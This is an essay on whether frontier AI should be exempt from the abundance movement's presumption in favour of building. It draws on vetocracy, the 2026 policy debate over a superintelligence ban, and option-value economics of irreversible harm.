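# Irreversible and catastrophic risk as a reason to exempt frontier AI from the presumption in favour of building

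## The case against too many vetoes, and why AI tests it

Vetocracy is a system in which so many parties can block a decision that useful projects stall. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined the word, which he defines as "rule by veto", and critics of American housing and energy policy have adopted it. They think that a block of flats or a power line needs too many permissions, and that there should be a presumption in favour of building. Some of them also want governments to restrict frontier AI, the most powerful kind, before anyone has proved that it does harm, which looks like the approach they object to elsewhere. Their reply, the exemption argument, is that the presumption does not cover frontier AI because its possible harms are global, irreversible and poorly understood, whereas building projects do harm that is local, reversible and familiar.

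### How vetoes turn into delay

In his 2016 essay for The American Interest, *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure*, Fukuyama listed the "veto players" that the US Constitution creates: a separately elected president, a powerful upper house, courts that can overturn laws, and states with powers of their own. In his account, the two parties overlapped enough to strike deals across these bodies for much of the twentieth century. Then the parties drew apart, interest groups grew richer and better organised, and the same checks began to produce stalemate.

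Similarly, a project such as a new rail line serves the broad public but hurts a particular group, which has the stronger motive to fight it. If the law lets every such group stop the line, a small part of the population can defeat the general interest.

Permits add delay because several agencies review the same project, often one after another. Fukuyama took an example from Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's book *Implementation*, a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, in the late 1960s. Several dozen agencies took an interest in the programme, and most of their approvals had to come in sequence. The approvals alone would have taken four and a half years under the best circumstances, even though the programme had few entrenched opponents and nobody needed to delay it deliberately.

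A lawsuit can harm a project even if it fails. According to Fukuyama's 2016 figures, only 5 percent of suits under California's environmental review law overturned a project, but many banks would not finance a project while a suit was pending. Agencies that fear a challenge also write longer reports. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Law and Economics of Permitting*, these reports cost little compared with the more expensive designs that builders choose partly to lower the risk of a suit, such as putting infrastructure underground.

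San Francisco is the standard housing example. According to the California housing department's *SF Housing Policy and Practice Review*, housing projects there in 2022 waited an average of 523 days for approval, then another 605 days for building permits. The next slowest places in California took 385 days for approval and 418 for permits. Together, San Francisco's averages suggest a wait of about three years before work can begin, though they do not follow a single set of projects from start to finish.

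One example is the SunZia power line, which runs 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona and sends most of its wind power on to California. The line and its wind farm cost $11 billion. Development began in 2008, according to Reuters' *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades*, though OK Energy Today's *SunZia starts supplying power* (2026) dates the proposal to 2006. The federal Bureau of Land Management approved the line in 2015, but the Defense Department and others had concerns about the route, and in 2021 the developer applied again to change it (Insurance Journal, 2023). Construction started in 2023, after roughly fifteen years of preparation, and the project was fully operational in June 2026. The last federal review took less than two years, so one slow office can't explain the total time. Permits may not account for all of the rest either, because a developer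 also has to find money and customers.

*Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow, 2025) cites estimates that urban transit costs three times as much to build in the United States as in other rich and middle-income countries. Permitting may explain only part of that gap.

In *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, Rinehart (2024) distinguishes vetocracy from regulation. Rules that govern conduct need judging on their own merits, whereas vetocracy concerns the many points at which a neighbour, a competitor or a slow agency can stop a project. His cases include a 20-unit affordable housing scheme near San Francisco, which a local attorney tried to halt by arguing that the city had not assessed its effects on traffic and scenic views, including the view from his own home.

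Fukuyama, too, objects to the number of vetoes. He cites Germany as a model, where a single authority typically has about six months to complete an environmental review and opponents have one month to sue. That authority can still refuse. In *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, he calls for cutting veto points and giving real authority to the parts of government that should be deciding. Someone could accept all this and still support one strong regulator for AI. The argument conflicts sharply with AI precaution only if it includes a further claim about what should happen when nobody has yet proved a case either way.

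### Abundance and the build-first presumption

The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson turned this complaint into a political programme in their book *Abundance* (2025), which addresses scarcities such as the shortage of starter homes and affordable doctors. *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (Frazier, 2025) summarises their method as settling on a substantive goal and working backwards, keeping the procedures that serve the goal and changing those that obstruct it. Their main example of failure is California's high-speed railway. The state planned to finish it by 2020, but the people meant to use it are still driving, and its cost has risen from $33 billion to $128 billion, partly because of long environmental reviews.

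Their model of success is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme for a COVID-19 vaccine. The government announced it in May 2020, gave drug companies new incentives and reformed the testing requirements without abolishing them. The first vaccines were ready that December. Abundance in this sense includes an active state that spends public money, and it is quite different from a general hostility to rules.

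The build-first presumption is the part of the argument that carries over to other fields. Under it, a project goes ahead unless someone shows that its harms outweigh its benefits. In a vetocracy, the builder has to satisfy every objector in turn, and silence or deadlock stops the project. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the objector, so the project proceeds if there is deadlock. Some proposed reforms would write this directly into law. Rinehart (2025), in *Eight Pathways to Overcome Vetocracy and Unlock Abundance*, recommends "shot clocks", deadlines after which an agency's failure to decide can count as approval. He also recommends exempting whole classes of minimal-impact projects from detailed review.

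That second proposal matters for AI because it sorts activities by how much harm they can do. Anyone who lets a broadband cable skip review because little can go wrong accepts that the right amount of review depends on the possible harm. The same reasoning would support a stricter rule for an unusually dangerous activity.

The presumption also relies on correcting problems after the fact. Catanzaro states the principle in *We Don't Need This Much Permitting* that what matters is whether building projects obey the law, not whether their builders promise in advance to do so. This is sensible for a warehouse, because an inspector who finds a violation can order repairs or close the site, and the loss in the meantime is bounded. The approach depends on someone being able to put things right later, and supporters of the exemption deny that this holds for frontier AI.

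The Niskanen Center contrasts today's scrupulous reviews, which abundance writers attack, with the lax process behind the highways of the 1950s, when governments bulldozed neighbourhoods with little consultation. So the default to build has failed before, even for ordinary infrastructure.

### Frontier AI and precaution

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training stronger ones. Which models qualify changes every few months. In November 2026 they included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the new releases that Zvi (2026) reviewed in *AI #195*. The term excludes small models, such as one that sorts a company's invoices, and the data centres in which companies train and run their models. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* describes residents fighting data centres with public meetings,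 air-quality standards and lawsuits, the same tools that abundance writers want to curb. But a data centre's demands on the local grid and water supply belong with the harms of other buildings. A person can want quick permits for data centres and still want limits on what companies train inside them.

Precaution means restricting an activity before its harm has been proved. It ranges from requiring tests before a product is sold to banning it outright. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports a public statement that takes a demanding version. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This would completely reverse the build-first burden of proof,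 because developers would have to establish safety and the ban would remain as long as experts disagreed.

Slowing frontier AI is awkward for the abundance movement in particular because the movement had counted on AI. Klein and Thompson open their book with a picture of a better future, and The New Republic points out that widely shared wealth from AI makes that future possible.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

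On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and again demanded a pause on advanced AI development. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. At about the same time, Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned over the danger of AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can do the research to produce its own stronger successors. Coxon thought such a system had a non-trivial chance of leading to human extinction.

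The columnist Matthew Yglesias, a long-standing advocate of looser zoning, wrote about the resignation on September 14 in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026). He set out to explain the right "order of operations" for preventing "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement". He wrote that many staff at the leading companies shared Coxon's fear, and that worry about safety was a large part of why people founded those companies. He said he was not trying to convert sceptics, and asked them only to argue about the risk itself instead of dismissing the people who worry about it as weird. The essay therefore assumes, without arguing for it, that the danger is real, which is the premise the exemption argument most needs.

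A week later, Pethokoukis (2026) objected from the other side in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He attributed calls for a permanent ban to people across the political spectrum with an "aversion to the risk and disruption" of technology-driven capitalism, and called such demands inevitable. He could be right about many supporters of a ban, but that would not settle whether the danger they fear is real. He had made a more specific objection in the headline of an earlier newsletter, *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026). Grading a product after its release instead of licensing it beforehand applies the build-first presumption to AI.

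The fullest argument for applying the case against vetoes to AI came in 2025 from Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas. He imagined a future shortage of computing power in which Congress sets aside more than $750 billion for chip-making but requires unanimous approval from a board drawn from five agencies. By 2031, only $50 billion has been paid out. In *From Paralysis to Progress*, written as Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, Frazier criticised actual state measures, namely an audit requirement then pending in New York, Colorado's reporting duties and a proposed oversight body in Vermont. He wrote that each might look prudent alone, but that lawmakers should adopt "a strong presumption of procedure-induced paralysis" and so expect the accumulated burden to stifle useful work.

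He gave three reasons. People with the time and money to use procedures come to control them, as homeowners dominate zoning hearings that future tenants never attend. Procedures also consume resources that could have gone into the goal they were meant to serve. Finally, uncertainty about the outcome stops some people from applying at all, so nobody counts what was lost. Frazier still wants rules for AI. He favours a federal baseline and prefers standards that specify results, including safety results, to instructions about process.

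His evidence comes mostly from housing and environmental review, and his claims about AI companies are a forecast, though it may be a good one, particularly for small firms facing fifty sets of state rules. But an audit or a reporting duty does not by itself let anyone stop a project, so by Rinehart's test it regulates conduct and should be judged on its merits. The zoning analogy is also weaker than it looks, because homeowners at a hearing defend a narrow interest against a broad one. If a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, the broad public would be at risk, and the companies racing to train it would have the narrow interest. Frazier can fairly answer that the patients and pupils who would have gained from a delayed AI tool are also unrepresented when the decision is made.

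Both camps can claim to speak for people who have no say in the decision, and the case against vetocracy does not settle which camp is right. Someone who accepts that case can consistently ask for precaution towards frontier AI only if the harms of AI differ in kind from those of a power line, and if the reasoning that exempts AI would not also justify holding back every other new technology.

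## The argument for treating frontier AI as an exception

The exemption argument has four steps.

1. The build-first presumption makes sense because people can correct a mistaken project, because its harms are bounded and local, and because they know the risks.
2. Frontier AI lacks these features.
3. Where these features are missing, the presumption loses its support.
4. So the presumption does not cover frontier AI.

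Any default will sometimes lead to the wrong decision, so a good one must keep the resulting harm limited and correctable. A city that wrongly permits a warehouse can correct the mistake later, and because the harm is local, other cities can watch and choose differently. Placing the burden of proof on objectors is also fair when a risk is familiar, since someone who opposes a gas plant can point to the record of hundreds of others. If a danger is poorly understood, objectors may fail to prove it only because nobody has the evidence yet, and the project then goes ahead whether or not it is dangerous.

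Suppose a project has a probability *p* of turning out badly and doing damage worth *L*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. Going ahead is better on average when *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*. For example, a block of flats might be worth $10 million to its city if it goes well, but have a one in ten chance of instead doing $20 million of damage before anyone puts things right. The expected loss is $2 million and the expected gain is $9 million, so the city should build. Officials can skip this calculation for each new block because *L* has a ceiling and they roughly know *p* for blocks of flats in general. Supporters of the exemption think nobody can put a ceiling on *L* for frontier AI or estimate *p* reliably. If they are right, nobody can assume in advance that the calculation favours building, though it still might.

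Step 3 holds only if the presumption has no other support, but its defenders offer several other reasons for it. A commenter on Slow Boring, Yglesias's newsletter, wrote that techno-optimists don't think all progress is good, but think it is a bad idea to let activists and officials decide which progress to allow. The venture capitalist Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, appealed to markets, where the people closest to the buyer know things that a central planner can't. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in The Free Press in March 2026 that a government may be tempted to slow AI but its enemies won't.

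Andreessen's appeal to markets depends on the features listed in step 1. In his account, markets impose discipline because a seller who loses customers either learns or leaves the market. This way of correcting mistakes fails when a mistake is permanent. But distrust of officials and fear of rivals could both be good reasons to keep building even if AI's harms were irreversible. The argument is therefore easier to defend if step 1 claims only that the listed features provide most of the support for the presumption. Its defenders then have to answer the other two worries separately.

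Proponents of the exemption also have to decide whether an activity must lack all of these features or only one. A dam can flood a valley permanently, but the loss is local and engineers understand it well. If permanence alone were enough for an exemption, the dam would lose the presumption in favour of building too. Requiring all the features to be missing keeps the exemption narrow, which matters when answering the objection that the argument proves too much.

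### What the conclusion leaves open

Step 4 only means that people should judge frontier AI on the evidence, without a presumption for or against building it. Similarly, under Rinehart's proposal to spare minimal-impact projects from detailed review, a larger project would be reviewed and might well pass.

The case for precaution also depends on an asymmetry premise, that the expected loss from wrongly letting frontier AI go ahead is greater than the expected loss from wrongly holding it back. In the terms used above, *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. Part of the support for this premise comes from option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The case for a particular law also depends on that law reducing the danger in practice.

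Cowen (2023) is best read as an attack on the asymmetry premise. He wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw what either would bring, and that we should respond to predictions of AI catastrophe with "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as unlikely. This doesn't weaken step 2, because if nobody can foresee what AI will do, then its risks are poorly understood, which is part of the argument for exemption.

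Cowen's other point is stronger. He thought that a long period of American safety and slow technological change was ending anyway, so standing still was not an option. He argued that a country that held back would suffer the upheaval and "quite possibly get nothing in return". It would also give up AI's help against other existential risks, and might leave China to lead. Anyone who assumes that waiting is harmless has to answer this. But uncertainty on both sides does not favour building either. Cowen's advice to "take the plunge" rested partly on his judgement that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, and he had said that nobody is good at making that kind of long-range forecast.

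Andreessen also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if someone stopped that AI from existing. The benefits could be very large, but they count towards *B*, which still has to be compared with *L*.

One can accept some rules for AI and still reject the reversed burden of proof. Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress, a group that promotes technological progress, took this view in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a 2024 exchange with the editor Clara Collier. He supported thorough tests before release, monitoring afterwards and advance planning by companies. He opposed licences for chips or training runs, and any new agency that would have to approve AI systems, especially one whose staff thought that each system must be "proven safe". Someone who accepted the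 four steps and rejected the asymmetry premise could reach much the same position.

Neutrality is harder to maintain in law, because companies keep developing models while people argue. In a column that Marginal Revolution (2026) excerpted in March, Cowen wrote that Congress had passed no explicit regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. He said that the companies kept national security officials informed, and that fear of stricter rules encouraged them to release relatively safe products. He thought this had worked fairly well but did not expect it to last. Under such a system, a company can train a stronger model unless someone steps in. Step 4 alone would not change that. A legislature needs a reason to prefer waiting during a deadlock, and the asymmetry premise would provide one.

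### An exception, or a condition all along

Two well-known replies to Andreessen's manifesto, both from late 2023, suggest different ways to understand the exemption. Yglesias, in Slow Boring, agreed that technological progress has been enormously good for people overall, but called it the "techno-optimist's fallacy" to infer that each particular technology is good. His main counterexample was fentanyl, whose makers and sellers have become much more productive over a decade, with disastrous results. He also mentioned crack and cigarettes, and pointed out that nobody can buy a tactical nuclear weapon at Walmart.

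Nuclear power was his more instructive case, because he thinks activists and regulators treated it far too harshly. They exaggerated the dangers of reactors and waste, which led to more pollution from coal. He still thinks some regulation is necessary, since flushing nuclear waste down the toilet would be very bad.

Yglesias is right about the logic. Medicines as a class have saved a vast number of lives, but it does not follow that a particular new pill is safe. Still, their good record is some reason to expect the pill to be good before anyone has tested it. Recognising the fallacy therefore rules out a guarantee that every technology is good, but not a presumption in favour of each one. To defeat that presumption for AI, someone has to show that AI differs from the technologies that built up the good record, which is the purpose of step 2. Yglesias did little to show this in 2023. He wrote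 that he was not qualified to say whether the companies' claims to be developing superintelligence were serious, though he thought that what they described was plainly risky.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to explain how AI differs from other technologies. His essay "My techno-optimism" endorsed much of the manifesto, according to Roberts (2023) in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*. The essay called for rapid technological progress, especially against climate change, but for more caution with AI. The physicist and writer Nielsen (2023) quoted the central passage in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. In it, Buterin called AI "a new type of mind" with a serious chance of overtaking human abilities, rather than "just another technology", and wrote that it is "worth being uniquely careful".

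Buterin's reasoning fits the four steps well. He thinks later technology often repairs the damage done by earlier technology, provided people make the effort, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic and could rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might leave nobody to repair the damage. He calls this a speculative hypothesis and warns against trusting such stories too readily, but thinks the arguments have survived enough scrutiny to justify some worry.

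Buterin also feared that people would lose control even if they survived, because humans could not keep giving orders to a far more intelligent machine. Nielsen doubted that a gap in intelligence leads so easily to a loss of control, noting that people still control chess even though computers play it far better than any human. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a chess program cannot act outside the game, whereas companies are building frontier AI to act in the world.

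Buterin accepted that AI is exceptional but was still very wary of the institutions that might restrain it. He complained about plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He preferred to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, an approach he called "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy.

The phrase "uniquely careful" suggests that the presumption in favour of building covers every technology except AI, but Yglesias's examples suggest that it only ever applied to activities whose harms people could contain and correct. Hardly anyone needed to state this condition, because flats and power lines seemed to meet it.

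The conditional reading is easier to defend. Opponents of ordinary projects also think their case is special, like the attorney near San Francisco who invoked the view from his home. A one-off exception gives no general way to tell his plea from Buterin's, but a condition applies the same test to both. Most builders already accept something like that test for nuclear weapons and street fentanyl, so they can only dispute whether AI meets the conditions, which is a question of fact. Under a condition, the presumption would also cover frontier AI again if researchers learned to predict and contain what the strongest models do, whereas an exception based on AI being a new type of mind might never lapse.

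The conditional reading has a drawback for its defenders, who have to apply the test everywhere. Some infrastructure may fail it, and so may other new technologies they would like to see built.

Andreessen replied differently to worries about AI in particular. In a June 2023 essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2023), he argued that each new technology sets off a "moral panic", spread by sincere "Baptists" and exploited by "Bootleggers". Past panics are a fair reason for scepticism, but the record could only include technologies whose failures humanity survived.

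It is also hard to reconcile with what optimists expect from AI. The manifesto predicts an "intelligence takeoff" to "unimagined heights". Yglesias (2026) pointed out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people who worry about AI safety make the same prediction about its power, but add a nontrivial chance of human extinction. He wrote that, in investment terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Someone who thinks AI is a bubble can easily reject step 2, but an optimist who expects AI to be the most powerful technology in history needs some other reason to believe that its mistakes will be correctable.

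### The single-dial objection

Some people might grant all of this and still oppose an exception for AI, because they think society can't make narrow ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 essay "The Dial of Progress" describes this view. He was puzzled that Cowen and Andreessen, whom he considers highly intelligent, had answered warnings about extinction with what he found very poor arguments. His theory was that they believe public debate can only turn a single dial, up towards more houses, energy and science or down towards more permissions and vetoes in every field. On this view, although the best policy would be to turn the dial up and make a careful exception for the risk of extinction, campaigning for that exception would just turn the dial down. The resulting AI rules would protect established companies and restrict everyday uses without stopping the real danger, so it would be better to promote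 progress in public and deal with the risk quietly.

There is a good case that restricting one technology makes restrictions on others more likely. Laws and agencies tend to outlast the fears that created them. A legislature that restricts one technology because of a forecast encourages opponents of the next one to bring forecasts too. Restrictions also meet too little resistance because, as Frazier noted, nobody counts the projects they discourage. If politics works this way, an AI rule will strengthen a habit of restriction that later blocks homes and medicines. It would then be unwise to act on the argument for exempting AI, even if that argument is sound.

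Andreessen's manifesto has some of this reasoning. He wrote that the bad ideas which "effectively outlawed fission" would be used against fusion next. Pethokoukis goes further. His newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, sorts the week's news into "Up Wing" items, which favour progress, and "Down Wing" items, which oppose it. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, from July 2026, he took New York's new one-year moratorium on very large data centres as evidence that the "Down Wingers" would not easily give up the strong position they had held for half a century.

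The single dial is a less certain account of Cowen, because it was Mowshowitz's guess about his motives. The guess fits Cowen's question in 2023 about what kind of civilisation "turns away from the challenge of dealing with more. . . intelligence", which treats a decision about AI as a test of a society's general confidence. It also fits his argument, as summarised in the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk.

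A March 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog, favours "perpetual interference" by the government that helps somewhat with safety and gives officials some control. Its author trusts private companies with strong AI more than the government, but expects a government that felt shut out to take over the whole industry. If that is right, a small restriction can prevent a large one, whereas on the single-dial view it makes a large one more likely.

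Cowen's columns from summer 2026 are also inconsistent about how easily AI could be slowed. In June, federal officials believed that users had partly bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which Anthropic denied. The government ordered the company to withhold the model from anyone who was not a US citizen, which in practice meant taking it down. Cowen, who sits on an advisory board at Anthropic, wrote that such a move could cripple AI progress in America and the world. In August, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered, "Not much," though he allowed that politics would affect the exact speed. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, so the order had not crippled progress even at the company it targeted.

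### Technologies restricted separately

Past restrictions suggest that people can limit a single technology without holding back the rest. Nielsen lists asbestos, leaded fuel, DDT and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as technologies that people gave up or restricted. He thinks people are quite good at this, even when an industry is making enormous profits. Refrigerator manufacturers switched to other coolants after governments phased out CFCs, and drivers switched to unleaded petrol.

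California is further evidence that different fields have different settings. According to another March 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, the state's rules make it effectively impossible to build a new smartphone factory, battery plant or shipyard for destroyers. San Diego has such a shipyard only because it dates from 1960, and nobody could rebuild it if it closed. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI developed their frontier models in California. The settings for software and manufacturing stayed far apart for decades, even if, as a defender of the single dial could reply, software needed few permits and restriction is only now catching up with it.

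These examples refute the claim that every restriction strengthens every other, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Asbestos and CFCs were fairly narrow products with substitutes, and governments mostly restricted them after scientists had found the harm. Precaution towards frontier AI would restrict a general-purpose technology before the harm had occurred. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, and it favours the sceptics. In the exchange with Crawford, Collier suggested that public fear of reactors in the 1970s grew out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and test fallout. She thinks the overregulation that followed was a terrible mistake, and she can easily imagine people who warn about AI causing a similar one.

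Crawford's position is more moderate than the single-dial view and easier to defend. He said that there is "not a single dial of progress" and that people should steer which technologies they create. But he complained that too few of those who talk about steering work out what to do in a specific field. Otherwise, he said, the wish to steer quickly turns into general calls to slow down or stop, and he thought this was already happening with AI. Mowshowitz partly agrees with the sceptics. He thinks that something like one dial exists in practice, and that he would turn it up very far if he could. But he recalls that during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the debate was mostly between more restriction and less, policy on masks and outdoor activities slowly became more sensible because some people kept arguing about the details. He suggested a trade in which people worried about AI also campaign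 for more housing and energy.

The single dial is a reason against AI rules only if those rules cause restrictions elsewhere, rather than just rising and falling with them. American nuclear power and construction both became harder from the 1970s, but the same public mood could have caused both, in which case leaving AI alone would not get more houses built. The nuclear example does suggest that restrictions can spread, but from weapons to reactors, which use the same physics and frightened the same people. If AI follows that pattern, a rule on training the strongest models is more likely to spread to data centres, medical software and small models that sort invoices than to housing. Anyone who relies on the asymmetry premise has to count those losses against holding frontier AI back.

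## What irreversibility means and why it can justify waiting

The asymmetry premise is most plausible if frontier AI might do irreversible harm, but "irreversible" is hard to define. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, pointed out that time runs only one way, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. An afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working can't be recovered. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Even building a highway is irreversible if described narrowly enough. Although a state can tear it up next year, it can't go back and use the land for something else this May.

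That definition alone would apply to a block of flats as much as to frontier AI. Sunstein thought that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two narrower ideas in mind. They may mean that a decision destroys flexibility by removing choices people would want once they knew more, or that it destroys something unique and irreplaceable.

People protect option value, the value of keeping a choice open, in ordinary life. A couple who are unsure whether they want another child may give up a lot to keep the possibility open. People also have more reason to take their time before marrying where divorce is difficult.

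Uniqueness has more to do with what people value. Engineers could dig an artificial channel to replace a wild river, but someone who loved the river for its origins and history would not accept the substitute. Sunstein meant that money does not fully replace such things. He did not conclude that they are infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to save a species, or even to see their friends. This is a reason to take the loss seriously, but a government can't work out from it how much to spend on prevention.

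Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses, because nobody would be left to make choices and nothing could replace what was lost. But the two senses support different arguments. Uniqueness is a reason to count a loss as very grave, whether or not anyone expects to learn more about the danger. The economic case for waiting rests on lost flexibility, which matters only if somebody will later learn something worth acting on.

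### Degrees of reversibility

Sunstein suggested asking how much it would cost to reverse a harm, rather than only whether it can be reversed. People can often restore developed land, at considerable expense, and they can replant a forest. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that the new forest may look like the old one but differ ecologically. Reversing a harm can also take a long time. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so for practical purposes nobody alive today will see the warming reversed. Death is the extreme case, because no amount of money or time can reverse it.

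Investments vary in how reversible they are. A firm can withdraw its money from a bank account and resell its office computers at a loss, but it can't recover what it spent on advertising.

For policy, irreversible harm is best understood as harm that nobody can later undo at an acceptable cost. It supports precaution only if it is also large. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but trivial. Sunstein compared irreversibility to an amplifier because it makes a serious harm worse but gives little reason to worry about a tiny one.

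### The forest model

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of flexibility by imagining a redwood forest that the authorities could either keep for recreation or open to clear-cutting. Claude Henry developed the same idea that year. The OECD gives a simple two-period version.

Clearing the forest now brings known benefits of *D₀* in the first period and *D₁* in the second. Keeping it brings *V₀* in the first period. In the second period, the forest turns out to be worth either a large amount, *V*high, with probability *p*, or a small amount, *V*low. The value could be high because, for example, the forest contains undiscovered genetic information.

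An ordinary cost-benefit study compares two final decisions:

- Clear the forest now: *D₀* + *D₁*
- Keep it forever: *V₀* + *p* × *V*high + (1 − *p*) × *V*low

But the owner can also keep the forest for one period, find out what it is worth, and then decide whether to clear it. In the OECD's example, an owner who has waited gets a total of 320 by keeping a valuable forest and 60 by keeping a poor one. Clearing either one at that stage brings 140. So the owner keeps the forest if it is valuable and clears it otherwise, which makes waiting worth *V₀* + *p* × *V*high + (1 − *p*) × *D₁*.

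Waiting is better than clearing the forest now if *p* × (*V*high − *D₁*) is greater than *D₀* − *V₀*. The left side is the expected gain from still having the forest if it turns out to be valuable. The right side is what the owner gives up by waiting one more period. Waiting is also better than promising to keep the forest forever, because the owner can still clear it if it turns out to be worth little.

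Waiting has value in the model because an owner who waits can still cut the trees down later, but can't make use of good news about the forest once they are gone. This doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk, since the model compares the options by their average payoffs. Environmental economists call the benefit of waiting "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from another quantity that does depend on people's dislike of risk. It is the amount by which waiting beats the better of the two final decisions. The OECD stresses that it is not an extra benefit of the forest to be added to recreation and timber. A proper comparison of building with waiting already includes it.

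### A worked example

Suppose a project has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of permanently losing 500. Building it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40 on average. If the only alternative is never to build, the builder should go ahead.

Now suppose that the builder can wait a year and will learn in that time whether the project is bad. The delay cuts the gain to 90, but the builder can cancel a bad project and lose nothing. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 90, or 81, which is about twice as much as building now. It reduces the expected gain by 9 but avoids an expected loss of 50, so the option value is 41.

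Changing either of two assumptions reverses the answer.

| Assumptions | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent and waiting reveals the truth | 40 | 81 |
| The builder can undo the harm, for a total loss of 20 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88 | 81 |
| The harm is permanent and waiting teaches nothing | 40 | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31 |

Waiting a year is a waste if mistakes are easy to fix, because the builder can find out by building. It is also a waste if the builder would learn nothing in that year, since they would give up part of the gain and then take the same gamble.

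With full learning, waiting is better whenever a bad outcome would cause a total loss of more than 90. A permanent loss of 50 would not justify the delay, but a harm that people could eventually repair, after 200 in damage and expense, would. The case for waiting therefore depends on mistakes causing large losses, and strictly permanent harm is only the extreme case.

### What waiting has to teach

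In practice, a year of study may catch only some bad projects. Say it catches them with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If *L* is the loss from a bad project and *c* is the part of the gain that delay destroys, waiting beats building now when

*d* × *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The left side is the expected loss that the study prevents, and the right side is the expected loss from the delay. In the example, the study is worth a year's wait if *d* is above 0.18, so catching one bad project in five would be enough.

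This shows how option value supports the asymmetry premise. Someone who proposes giving up frontier AI forever has to weigh its danger against its entire benefit, *B*, while someone who proposes a delay has to weigh the danger that the delay would remove against *c*, which could be much smaller than *B*. Cowen warns that a country which holds back may get nothing in return, which amounts to claiming that *c* is nearly as large as *B*. If he is right, the builder in the example should go ahead, even if waiting would reveal the whole truth.

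Learning more does not help unless it could change the decision. Suppose a year of research will show that the chance of disaster is either 5 percent or 15 percent, with equal probability. Building after the delay is worth 60.5 if the chance is 5 percent and 1.5 if it is 15 percent. The builder goes ahead in both cases, so waiting is worth the average of 31, the same as if nobody had learned anything.

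The exemption argument counts poor understanding of frontier AI's risks as a reason against building it. Such ignorance strengthens the case for waiting only if people would learn more about the risks during the wait. The OECD says that delay gains nothing if people can't resolve their ignorance.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". For a technology, this means learning about its dangers as time passes, without scaling it up. If people learn about frontier AI mainly by building and using it, *d* could be close to zero during a pause. The choice would then be between building now and never building. In the example, never building would be better only if the possible loss were above 900, and the case for it would rest on the size of the loss,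 not on option value.

### When more expected learning favours commitment

Expecting to learn more does not always justify staying more flexible, as Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. He compared decision-makers who face the same uncertainty today but expect different amounts of information before their next choice. He counted one source of information as better than another only if everyone who might use it would do at least as well with it as with the other.

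When a choice is all-or-nothing and also settles what happens next, the prospect of better information can only make the flexible option more attractive, because information is useless to someone who has no choices left. Epstein found the same for a planner who can pave farmland but can't turn a highway back into a farm. The more the planner expects to learn before the next round of building, the less land the planner paves now.

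Saving is less straightforward. It is the flexible choice, because money that has been spent is gone. Someone who will soon learn more about the return on an investment has a reason to save more now, to have more to invest when the information comes. But they can also expect to invest better, so they can worry less about the future and spend more today. In Epstein's model, which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much people dislike gambling with a given share of their wealth. Expecting more information makes people save more if this measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

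He also considered a firm that has to buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers after learning more about that price. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm buys fewer machines when it expects better information. If they can't, it may buy more, because extra workers would be little use without machines to run if the price turned out to be high.

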